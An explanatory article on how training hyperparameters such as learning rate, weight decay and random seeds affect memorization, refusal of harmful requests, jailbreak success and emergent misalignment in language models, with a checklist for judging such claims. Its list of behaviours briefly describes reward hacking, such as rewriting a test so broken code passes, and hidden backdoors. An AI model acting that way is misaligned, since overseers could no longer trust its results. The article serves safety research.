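# How ordinary training hyperparameters affect safety-relevant behavior in language models

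## What training hyperparameters are and which behaviors are at issue

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to fit the data. Training hyperparameters are values that the developer chooses, before or during training, to control this adjustment. They include how far the weights move at each step, how much text each step uses, and how often the same text is repeated.

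Developers choose hyperparameters mostly for performance and cost. They want a low loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) without wasted computing time or a run that fails partway through. The same choices may also affect how much private text a model can recite, whether it refuses a request for help with a weapon, or how readily it agrees with a user who is wrong. The evidence on these other effects is patchier because research on pretraining settings has mostly looked at the loss, as *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) points out.

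### One training run, stage by stage

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its data, code and most of its settings are public (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The version discussed here has 7 billion weights and writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Pretraining comes first and takes nearly all the computing time. The model works through 5.93 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text, predicting the next token at every position. After each batch of about 4.2 million tokens, an algorithm called the optimizer moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss on that batch, for a total of roughly 1.4 million steps. The main choices at this stage are the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size and the weight decay. Developers judge them by the loss on held-out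 text and by whether the run stays stable. Two shorter stages of the same kind of training follow, one on higher-quality text and one on long documents.

Fine-tuning follows pretraining and is a shorter round of training on chosen examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are prompts with good responses, and the model learns to predict the responses. The dataset is far smaller than in pretraining, so developers often train on it more than once. They also lower the learning rate, because large steps on a small dataset can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities or behaviors when it trains on something new.

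The last stages teach the model which of its possible answers are better. In preference training, each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected response, and training makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The Olmo team used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for this. In reward training, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also choose settings here such as the number of responses per prompt and the strength of a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its outputs away from those of a reference model.

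| Stage (Olmo 3 7B Think) | Peak learning rate | Batch | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.0003 | 4.2 million tokens | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Higher-quality text | 0.0002 | 2.1 million tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Long documents | 0.0002 | 4.2 million tokens | 50 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.00005 | 1 million tokens | two passes over the data |
| Preference training | 0.00000008 | 128 pairs | 150,000 pairs, one pass |
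| Reward training | 0.000001 | 64 prompts, 8 responses each | 1,400 steps |

The learning rate drops by a factor of almost 4,000 between pretraining and preference training. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of post-training (everything after the base model) is underdeveloped, so they chose settings by running each stage several times and comparing the results. For the 32-billion-weight model's supervised fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates in parallel. In preference training they varied the learning rate and the amount of data, because performance rose and then fell, peaking at a different point for each task. Pretraining values often come from trial runs too. The 70-billion-weight model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) was trained with twice its predecessor's peak learning rate because the higher value did better in tests. This kind of search selects the values that score best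 on the chosen measures and gives no information about behaviors that weren't measured.

### The AdamW update

The optimizer turns these settings into changes in the weights. For years the usual choice for language models has been AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced. At step $t$ it takes the gradient $g_t$, the slope of the loss with respect to one weight, and updates two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

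$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Then it moves the weight $\theta$. In the notation of Han and colleagues, with their two steps written as one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t \;-\; \gamma_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} \;-\; \gamma_t \lambda\, \theta_t$$

$\gamma_t$ is the learning rate, which scales how far each step moves the weights, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little toward zero. The hats mark averages that have been corrected for starting at zero, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ (often 0.9 and 0.95) set how far back the averages reach. The fraction in the middle is close to 1 or −1 when recent gradients agree and close to 0 when they cancel out, so the learning rate is roughly the farthest the gradient will move a weight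 in one step.

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each weight shrinks by their product, 0.003 percent, per step, apart from the gradient update. A weight of 0.5 loses 0.000015 to decay, while the gradient term can move it by about 0.0003, twenty times as much. But the gradient term often changes sign from batch to batch, while the decay always pulls toward zero and compounds over many steps. This is why weight decay comes up again in the discussion of memorization.

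How much a given weight decay shrinks the weights depends on the implementation. Loshchilov and Hutter multiplied the decay by a schedule factor but not by the learning rate, so with that factor at 1, a decay of 0.1 would remove a tenth of every weight at each step. The widely used PyTorch implementation scales the decay by the learning rate, as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) notes, so the shrinkage per step depends only on the product of the two settings. This complicates experiments, because doubling the learning rate while leaving the weight decay at 0.1 also doubles the shrinkage per step.

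Weight decay was first used to prevent overfitting, in which a model's close fit to its training examples does not carry over to new ones. In language models it now serves mainly to stabilize training and lower the loss, according to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026). D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues reached much the same view from experiments in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024). They found that in training with nearly one pass over the data, weight decay had no regularizing effect but lowered training loss and improved stability in low-precision arithmetic. The reduction in loss can be tiny. For a model with 130 million weights, *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) reports a held-out loss of 3.112 with no decay, 3.100 with a decay of 0.1 and 3.096 with 0.2, a spread of about half a percent.

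Many recent pretraining recipes nonetheless use a weight decay near 0.1, and many use no dropout (explained below). Han and colleagues call 0.1 a kind of default. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), whose larger model has 1.6 trillion weights, uses this value, as does *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) for its 1- and 8-billion-weight models. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) uses it with no dropout in much smaller models. Weight decay can differ in later training stages. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) lists the values for OLMo 2 1B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, as 0.1 late in base training, zero in supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and 0.01 in reward training.

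Apte describes a shift since 2025 from AdamW toward Muon, an optimizer that reshapes the update to each weight matrix as a whole so that no direction in it dominates. *DeepSeek-V4* uses Muon for most weights and AdamW for the rest. Weight decay has the same form in both optimizers, so much of the reasoning about it carries over, but results from experiments with AdamW may not hold for Muon.

### The other settings

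The learning-rate schedule sets how the learning rate changes during training. It starts with a warmup, which raises the rate gradually because full-sized steps at the beginning can destabilize a run, and it usually ends with a decay that lets the weights settle. A cosine schedule starts lowering the rate as soon as the warmup ends, while a warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it at its peak for most of the run. The smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, for example, held its peak rate of 0.00027 for most of training and dropped to a tenth of that late in the run.

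Batch size is the number of examples or tokens that the optimizer averages over in one step. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient and keeps more processors busy, but the optimizer takes fewer steps on the same text. Developers may change the batch size during training. For example, training for the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model started with small batches that grew to 75.5 million tokens.

An epoch is one full pass over the training data. Pretraining often uses only one because text is plentiful. For later stages, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists two epochs for supervised fine-tuning and one for preference training. When developers repeat data because they have too little, they also have to change other settings. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that more repetition required more weight decay, as high as 1.6 in a model with 30 million weights.

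Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, which keeps predictions from depending on a few units working together. Older language models such as GPT-2 used a rate of 10 percent. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025, *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*) got better models without dropout in single-epoch pretraining, at sizes up to 1.4 billion weights. They still used it for fine-tuning that lasted several epochs.

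The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with different weights, though nobody expects one seed to be better than another. The Allen Institute released three versions of one OLMo 2 1B training stage, with seeds 42, 666 and 42069.

Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Liu and colleagues describe it as tuning a low-rank subspace of the network. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 correction is the product of two thin matrices with about 131,000 entries in total, under 1 percent of the 16.8 million in the original. The rank is also a hyperparameter. Developers choose LoRA mainly because it saves memory.

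### The behaviors

Seven kinds of behavior matter here.

- Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce, or reveal that it saw, particular training examples.
- Behavior outside the training data is what a model does on tasks and inputs unlike the ones it trained on.
- Refusal is declining a harmful request, and the usual measure is the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing (many papers call it attack success rate).
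- Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with deliberate security holes.
- Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.
- Reward hacking is earning a high score in training by a route the designers did not intend, for instance by rewriting a test so that a broken program passes.
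- A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input, and the concern is whether it survives later training meant to remove it.

Forgetting can help or hurt, depending on what the model forgets. A developer who fine-tunes a model wants its refusals to last and any backdoor to disappear. Gentle settings that preserve the refusals could plausibly preserve the backdoor too, so there may be no setting that is safer in both respects.

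### A weak and a strong form of the question

The weak form of the question is whether changing a setting changes a behavior at all. It often does, and the result is often unsurprising. For example, Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers into a late stage of OLMo 2 1B's training up to 32 times each. Memorization, measured by the trace a paper left in the model's predictions, grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. Similarly, a learning rate high enough to wreck a model would change its refusals along with everything else about it.

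The strong form of the question is whether the behavior still differs among runs that perform equally well. If it does, the problem is harder to notice, because a developer comparing two such runs on the usual measures will see a tie and may unknowingly pick the worse-behaved model. The half-percent spread across weight-decay values above suggests that near-ties are not rare.

Two studies give some reason to take the strong form seriously. D'Angelo and colleagues trained image classifiers with the same weight decay but different initial learning rates, then lowered the rate to the same small value for the second half of every run. The models ended with equal training loss and equally large weights, but they made different numbers of errors on new images, and only high initial rates gave the best results. In language models, Han and colleagues found that the weight decay that gave the lowest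 loss after pretraining was often not the one that gave the best results after fine-tuning. For a Llama-2-style model with a billion weights, a weight decay of 0.5 gave the lowest pretraining loss, while 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning.

Whether two runs perform equally well can depend on the measure. They may match on training loss, held-out loss or benchmark scores, and a match on one does not guarantee a match on the others. A matched-loss comparison uses training loss, comparing runs with different settings at the point where they fit the training data equally well. This rules out the explanation that one model learned its examples more thoroughly, but users might still find one model more capable than the other.

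## Telling the effect of a setting from chance and from more training

Researchers usually test a setting with a sweep, in which they train the same model several times, change one setting from run to run, and compare the results. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model at two learning rates, and the copy trained at the higher rate answers 25 percent of harmful requests while the other answers 20 percent. The learning rate may be the cause, but the 5-point gap could also come from the particular requests and responses in the test, or from random choices made during each training run. Or the higher rate may simply have trained the model further, so that a longer run at the lower rate would have given the same result. Each of these three alternatives needs its own check: more test responses for the first, more random seeds for the second, and a comparison at matched loss for the third.

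### Noise in the measurement

A harmful-response rate is an average over a limited number of requests. If a model answers a share $p$ of $N$ independent requests, the measured rate has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate over an endless supply of similar requests. If models A and B are tested separately, the standard error of the difference between their rates is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$.

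Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, as an example. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of 4 points. The difference between two such models' scores has a standard error of about 6 points, so the scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant at the conventional 5 percent level.

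Part of this noise comes from the choice of questions. The rest comes from the responses, because a language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token. Averaging several responses per question reduces the response noise. Comparing the two models question by question reduces the noise from the choice of questions, since similar models tend to do badly on the same ones. Wang estimates that doing both lowers the smallest detectable difference on HumanEval from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

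Response noise affects refusals too. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures, and another language model judged whether each response refused, partly complied or complied. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests drew more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label on 92.5 percent of requests. Agreement was 98.7 percent at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. With ten responses drawn across all the temperatures, agreement reached 97.8 percent.

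Some of this instability comes from the labels. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with mixed labels fell from 25 to 11 percent. The judge also sometimes labeled identical responses differently. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels for 9 of those requests.

Such flips are a serious problem for a claim about one particular request, but they affect an overall rate less, because flips toward refusal and flips toward compliance partly cancel. They are also easy to average out, since generating a new response takes far less compute than a new training run.

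### Variation between training runs

*Projected Distillation* (2026) separates the evaluation seed, which determines the responses drawn from one fixed model, from the training seed, which affects the model's weights. Error bars computed over evaluation seeds leave out the variation between training runs, which can be the larger part, and drawing more responses from the same model cannot measure it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated its fine-tuning, changing only the seed, and found that variation between runs was about twice as large as the sampling error researchers usually report.

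Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, looked for the same variation in refusals. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, for five epochs. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset and kept every other setting fixed. They measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs, that share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

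That 9-point range appears to come from responses sampled at temperature 0.7, so it includes some sampling noise. With 440 requests, the standard error from this noise is at most 2 points per model, which would typically spread five measurements over 4 or 5 points. The training seed probably accounts for much of the rest, but this range is the largest of many, so it overstates the usual spread.

Large effects were still clear. Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score substantially for every combination of model and dataset. The effect of temperature was smaller. The Llama models scored worse on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one run might have concluded the opposite.

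### How much depends on the pretraining run

Fraser and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning seed. Repeating pretraining takes much more compute, and Chang, Kuo and colleagues (*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, 2026) could study the effect of the pretraining seed only because the Allen Institute had already released suitable models. Those models covered 25 data recipes (ways of choosing and filtering the pretraining text), with three pretraining seeds for each. Chang and colleagues gave each of the 75 base models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models with a billion weights each.

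They then tested the models on 3,212 jailbreaks, prompts that word a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. Each model answered each prompt 20 times. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the correlation between their non-refusal rates across the prompts, correcting for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt. A correlation of 1 means that the two models' rates rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, while a correlation near 0 means that knowing which jailbreaks work on one model doesn't help predict which work on the other.

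| What the two models share | What differs | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and safety data | Post-training seed | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data and seed, safety data | Pretraining run (one data recipe only) | 0.844 |
| Pretraining data, safety data | Pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Safety data | Pretraining data and seed | 0.779 |
| Pretraining run | Safety data (one data recipe only) | 0.558 |

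A new pretraining seed lowers the correlation by 0.173, and new pretraining data lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 data recipes, and the gap between the first and third rows also appeared in models with 150 and 300 million weights. This matters to anyone who tests a single model, because the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the most effective in 67 percent of pairs when the post-training seed changed, but in only 27 percent when the pretraining seed changed.

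For the second row, Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, with identical starting weights and data order. The correlation in which jailbreaks worked averaged 0.844, close to the 0.814 for different seeds on the same data. If the seed determined which jailbreaks work, the reruns should have matched the original almost perfectly.

The likely reason is that graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, which produces tiny rounding differences that grow during training. In a separate test, most of the weight matrices already differed after the first step. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no detectable difference either. Recording a seed is therefore not enough to reproduce a model's weak points, and there is little point in looking for a safe pretraining seed.

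In these models, the pretraining run mostly determined which prompts worked, but the data recipe had more influence on how often a model failed overall. The data recipe explained 49 percent of the variance in average non-refusal rate among the 150 models, the pretraining run 32 percent and the post-training seed 19 percent. This is compatible with the table because a correlation ignores the overall failure rate. If one data recipe made a model fail 10 percentage points more often on every prompt, the correlation would still be 1.

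The estimate of 49 percent for the data's share is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of 12 to 70 percent. With a second judge model, the data's share dropped to 23 percent and the pretraining run's share rose to 49 percent. The main judge also mistook many refusals for compliance, and a manual audit lowered the average non-refusal rate from 53 to 28 percent. Human labels for four of the models still showed more agreement between models from the same pretraining run than between models from different runs.

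The main finding, that the pretraining run dominates, holds only while the safety training stays fixed. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in fine-tuning with other public ones, models from the same pretraining run correlated at only 0.558 (last row of the table).

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, concluded more firmly that pretraining has the larger effect. They studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90 percent survival rate" to one with a "10 percent mortality rate", and found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same data. But their main comparison was between OLMo and T5, which differ in design and pretraining data as well as in their seeds, so it is not surprising that pretraining mattered more.

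The 150 models were not used to test hyperparameters, but the variation among them shows roughly how large a setting's effect must be to stand out from chance. The standard deviation of the average non-refusal rate was 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 points between post-training seeds. Noise from sampling the responses contributed 0.15 points. Comparing two data recipes using one model from each gave the wrong order 23 percent of the time, judged against the averages of all six models per recipe. There is no obvious reason why two values of weight decay would be easier to rank.

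Extra fine-tuning runs are a poor substitute for extra pretraining runs. One base model with four post-training seeds gives a standard error of 2.9 points, while two base models with one seed each give 2.4. But pretraining takes far more compute. Even for these small models, one pretraining run took about 745 H200 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 30 for fine-tuning and preference training. Larger models might vary less, but few groups have the compute to test this.

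### A significant difference that isn't one

The developer with two learning rates can now check the 5-point gap. Suppose the test used 1,000 requests for each model. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{1000} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{1000}} \approx 0.019$$

or 1.9 points. The gap is 2.7 times as large, and chance in the choice of requests would produce such a gap less than one time in a hundred. Many papers would call this significant.

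Now suppose that the post-training seed makes each model's rate vary with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, as in Chang and colleagues' models. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 3.0 points from the seeds alone, and $\sqrt{1.9^2 + 3.0^2} \approx 3.5$ points with measurement noise included. The gap is 1.4 times this standard deviation, and two runs at the same learning rate would differ by at least that much about one time in seven.

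Testing on 10,000 requests instead of 1,000 would hardly help, since the total noise would still be about 3.0 points. Training with five seeds for each learning rate would cut the seeds' contribution from 3.0 to 1.3 points. A longer sweep makes the gap due to chance larger if the developer compares only the best and worst settings. With six settings that have no effect, one run each would typically leave 5 or 6 points between the best and the worst.

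*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) fine-tuned an image-and-text model on training sets of four sizes, always with seed 42. The error fell steadily from 0.049 to 0.035 as the set grew, and the confidence interval for one of the steps excluded zero. When all four sizes were repeated with three new seeds, the average errors ranged from 0.0397 to 0.0407, a difference of one test item in a thousand, and the benefit of more data disappeared.

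Estimating noise without repeated runs can also hide real effects. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) switched design choices on and off in small language models, at first with one seed per combination. With no repeated runs, it estimated the noise from the spread of the effects themselves and got 0.0102 nats (the unit of the loss). Once runs were repeated, the standard error of an effect averaged over two seeds was 0.0013 nats.

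Some reported effects are too large for this kind of doubt to matter much. The fall in harmful responses from 16 to 5 percent, discussed under fine-tuning, is 11 points, more than three times the 3.5 points above. Most of the doubtful cases are gaps of a few points between single runs.

### Runs that have simply trained further

Running more seeds can establish that a setting reliably changes a behavior, but not how. A higher learning rate, a second epoch or a smaller batch size can each make the model fit its training examples more closely. If a behavior steadily worsens as the fit improves, a sweep over any of these settings will show an effect, even if the setting has no effect beyond that of more training.

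*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that a lower learning rate removed 76.5 percent of emergent misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the performance on the intended task. Stopping early also avoided misalignment in most cases, so the lower rate may have helped only because it trained the model less.

Researchers comparing training runs must choose what to hold equal, such as epochs, examples or steps, and the choice affects the result. Fraser and colleagues point out that training on two datasets of different sizes with the same batch size and number of epochs takes different numbers of steps. In its batch-size sweep, *Neurograf v1* (2026) compared runs after equal numbers of examples, so the runs with larger batches had taken fewer steps. It also used the same learning rate throughout, so it claims only that the winner was the best combination tested, not that its batch size is best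 in general.

A matched-loss comparison compares models that fit the training data equally well. The researcher saves each model at regular intervals during training, measures its loss on the same training examples, and compares the models saved at a loss that every run reached. If the difference in behavior disappears, the setting acted through the amount of training, and stopping earlier would have had the same effect. If the difference remains over several seeds, as it did in D'Angelo and colleagues' image classifiers, the setting had an effect beyond the amount of training. Learning-rate experiments on language models test for the same kind of effect on tasks outside the training data.

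How closely the runs being compared should match depends on the size of the effect. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compared two optimizers from identical starting weights, at training losses within 2% of each other. With large language models, researchers often have to accept a looser match.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss but behaved better than the other, which would suggest that a schedule can teach the narrow task with less broad misalignment. They recorded the largest gap in behavior they found, on scales from 0 to 100.

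With 24 test questions, the largest gap was between 10 and 19 points, depending on the question set and the scoring. With 200 to 320 questions, it shrank to between 1.5 and 4 points. Most of the apparent advantage came from picking the most extreme pair on a small test, so the comparison would have been misleading at 24 questions even with the losses taken into account. Zhang and colleagues concluded that training loss mostly determined the misalignment in their setup, and their results support this, but only for one model and one dataset.

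Matching runs by loss has technical pitfalls. A run with a high learning rate may reach the chosen loss halfway through, before its schedule has lowered the rate, while a slower run reaches it only at the end. The two models then differ in how far the learning rate has decayed, as well as in the setting under study. Dropout raises the training loss while it is active, so researchers have to switch it off before measuring the loss.

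*Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) notes that two models with the same held-out loss can still compute different functions. Changing only the random seed can produce such differences. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on a set of yes-or-no questions with five seeds. Accuracy barely changed, but pairs of the resulting models disagreed on about 5 percent of the questions on average.

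Matching models on behavior also doesn't guarantee that they will respond alike to further training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, trained versions of OLMo 2 1B that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the versions scored within about one point of each other on refusal, capability and instruction following. Identical preference training then lowered refusal by 32 points in the version whose pretraining ended on web text, and by 24 points in the one whose pretraining ended on safety text. The gap was 8.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.9 over three seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The versions already differed before preference training, in a way that none of the tests had detected.

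In practice, the comparison without matched losses is also the relevant one for a developer who trains for a fixed two epochs. That developer gets the final model, and users are no safer because an earlier checkpoint would have behaved better. Matching losses becomes important when deciding what to change, since a shorter run may be an easier fix than a new learning rate.

### A checklist for claims about settings

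A claim that some setting makes a model safer or less safe should hold up against these questions.

- How many training runs stand behind each value of the setting? With one run each, a gap of a few points could easily be chance.
- Do the error bars cover new training runs, or only new requests and responses?
- Did the researchers repeat the stage at which the setting acts? For a pretraining setting, fine-tuning the same base model several times is not enough.
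- How many requests did the test include, at what temperature and with how many responses each? Did anyone check the judge against human labels?
- How many values and measures did the researchers try, and is the reported gap the largest of them?
- Does the difference remain at equal training loss? If nobody checked, "more training" is still a possible explanation.
- Does the result hold when the other settings change? Ning, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics*, repeated three earlier studies of models' linguistic abilities with modestly different settings, and some of the conclusions changed.

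## Memorization of training data

A given passage usually appears only once or a few times among the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. Every later training step adjusts the same weights to fit other text. Whether the model can still reproduce the passage at the end depends on how much of the weight changes from training on that passage survives. Part of weight decay's effect on this can be derived directly from the update rule.

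### How weight decay erases old updates

Let $u_t$ stand for the gradient part of the AdamW update at step $t$ (the fraction in the equation given earlier). The update is then

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\gamma_t\lambda)\,\theta_t - \gamma_t u_t$$

At step $s$, the text in the batch contributes $-\gamma_s u_s$ to the weights. The next step multiplies everything already in the weights, including this contribution, by $1-\gamma_{s+1}\lambda$. The step after that multiplies it by $1-\gamma_{s+2}\lambda$, and so on. After $T$ more steps, the share of the contribution that remains is

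$$w = \prod_{i=s+1}^{s+T}(1-\gamma_i\lambda) \;\le\; e^{-\lambda\bar\gamma T}$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the average learning rate over those steps. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, call this product the cumulative weight decay. To find when it falls to 1 percent, set the right-hand side to 0.01 and solve for $T$:

$$T = \frac{\ln 100}{\lambda\bar\gamma}$$

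With a weight decay of 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.0003, the direct contribution falls to 1 percent after 4.605 / 0.00003, or about 153,500 steps. It halves after about 23,100 steps. With a weight decay of 0.3, it falls to 1 percent after about 51,200 steps. Olmo 3's pretraining took roughly 1.4 million steps. In a run of that length with a weight decay of 0.1, the direct contribution of the first half would fall below 1 percent by the end, even if the average learning rate were only 0.0001.

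The learning rate enters the formula in the same way as the weight decay, so its schedule matters too. Suppose a run ends with 50,000 steps at an average rate of 0.00003. With a weight decay of 0.1, 86 percent of what was in the weights before those steps remains after them. Text that the model trains on just before the rate drops therefore makes a large change to the weights that fades little afterward.

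The formula covers only an early update's direct contribution. The update also alters the gradients of every later step, and these indirect effects can outlast the original term. Later text can overwrite a memory long before weight decay erases it. The formula alone therefore can't determine how long a model remembers something, and its predictions need to be checked by experiment.

### Benchmark questions in the pretraining data

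Bordt and colleagues ran such a check with contaminated benchmarks, which are tests whose questions have leaked into the training data. They trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion weights on educational web text. They inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random positions in that text, repeating each between 4 and 144 times, and held back 10,000 other benchmark questions. They could then measure memorization by comparing a model's accuracy on the two groups. They also removed near-duplicates so that an inserted question would not give away the answer to a held-out one.

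Repeating the inserted questions in the training data raised accuracy on them, but the advantage shrank as the total amount of training text grew. In a model with 350 million weights, four copies of a question raised accuracy by 11 points and 144 copies raised it by 51. A common rule of thumb, named after the Chinchilla model, recommends about 20 training tokens per weight. When the 124-million-weight model trained on twice that amount, 12 copies of a question gave an advantage of 18 points. At 15 times the recommended amount, the advantage was too small to detect.

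To observe forgetting directly, the researchers put all the copies into one early stretch of training and then continued on clean text. After another 12.5 billion tokens of fresh text, even questions that had appeared 144 times gave no advantage in accuracy. When the later training instead cycled through the same 100 million tokens, forgetting stalled before the advantage was gone.

They then continued training the contaminated model at four weight decay values, keeping everything else fixed. The model forgot faster at higher values. The forgetting curve spans 62,500 steps at a weight decay of 0.1 and 120 steps at the highest value. At all four values, the trace of the 144-copy questions faded faster than the cumulative weight decay.

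Seed noise could not produce differences that large, but the results at extreme weight decay values are hard to interpret. The trace is the gap in loss between inserted and held-out questions, which would also shrink in a model that was getting worse at everything. Comparing 0.1 with no weight decay is closer to a choice a developer might face. Without weight decay, the model still forgot a great deal, but somewhat more slowly. When the model trained with 0.1 had lost its whole advantage on the 144-copy questions, the model without weight decay still had a statistically significant advantage. Within the ordinary range, the effect seems real but modest, and it appears mainly in heavily repeated text.

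Forgetting also occurs in a larger model. Bordt and colleagues took OLMo-7B, an earlier Allen Institute model, partway through its pretraining and trained it on the questions from four benchmarks, four times each. Its accuracy on them rose by an average of 17 percentage points. After 25,000 more steps of ordinary pretraining, 87 percent of that gain had disappeared. With the worked example's settings, the formula predicts that 47 percent of a direct contribution would remain after 25,000 steps. The experiment did not vary weight decay, so it doesn't show how much of the forgetting was due to weight decay.

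The researchers had to rely on the formula for complete large runs. They estimate that the direct contributions from the first 40 percent of OLMo-7B's training had decayed to almost nothing by the end. For Llama 3 405B, the figure is the first 10 percent, assuming Meta used a weight decay of 0.1. They conclude that both models have probably forgotten this early data. The formula may understate forgetting, since the 124-million-weight model lost all measurable advantage on its contaminated questions even though, by the formula, a visible share of its starting weights remained at the end of training.

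None of these experiments tested private data. Benchmark questions resemble a lot of other text, unlike phone numbers or passwords, and Bordt and colleagues warn that models may forget such private strings at a different rate. The finding that the first 40 percent is forgotten therefore may not apply to customer records.

### Weight decay in larger models

There is also some reason to doubt that weight decay works against memorization at every size. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints. They split the change in a model's loss on a sequence $x$ at each step into separate parts, one of which comes from weight decay. For a small step, this part is approximately

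$$\Delta\ell_{\text{decay}}(x) \approx -\gamma\lambda\;\theta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)$$

Weight decay hinders memorization of $x$ if shrinking all the weights slightly would raise the loss on $x$, and aids it if shrinking them would lower that loss.

The study counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. For each model, it sampled 32 memorized sequences that occur more than five times in the training data and 32 that occur at most five times, along with matching groups of sequences that the model had not memorized. In the one-billion-weight model, weight decay promoted forgetting of the frequent sequences throughout training, mostly in the lower layers. For the rare sequences, its effect faded to about zero in the second half of training. Weight decay caused less forgetting in larger models, and in the largest, with 6.9 billion weights,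 it slightly favored memorization on average.

Eichin and colleagues never varied the weight decay, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that did. They simulated single updates from saved checkpoints. Because Pythia's optimizer states are not public, they left out the running average of the gradient and estimated the average of its square. The result describes the direction of weight decay's effect at given moments in one run, but does not establish how a run with a different weight decay would have ended.

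Bordt and colleagues did change the setting, so their study is better evidence about cause, but their model had 124 million weights. The two findings are compatible if the effect weakens as models get larger. In that case, the estimate for Llama 3 405B is doubtful, because it assumes that a model more than 3,000 times larger forgets at least as fast as the formula predicts.

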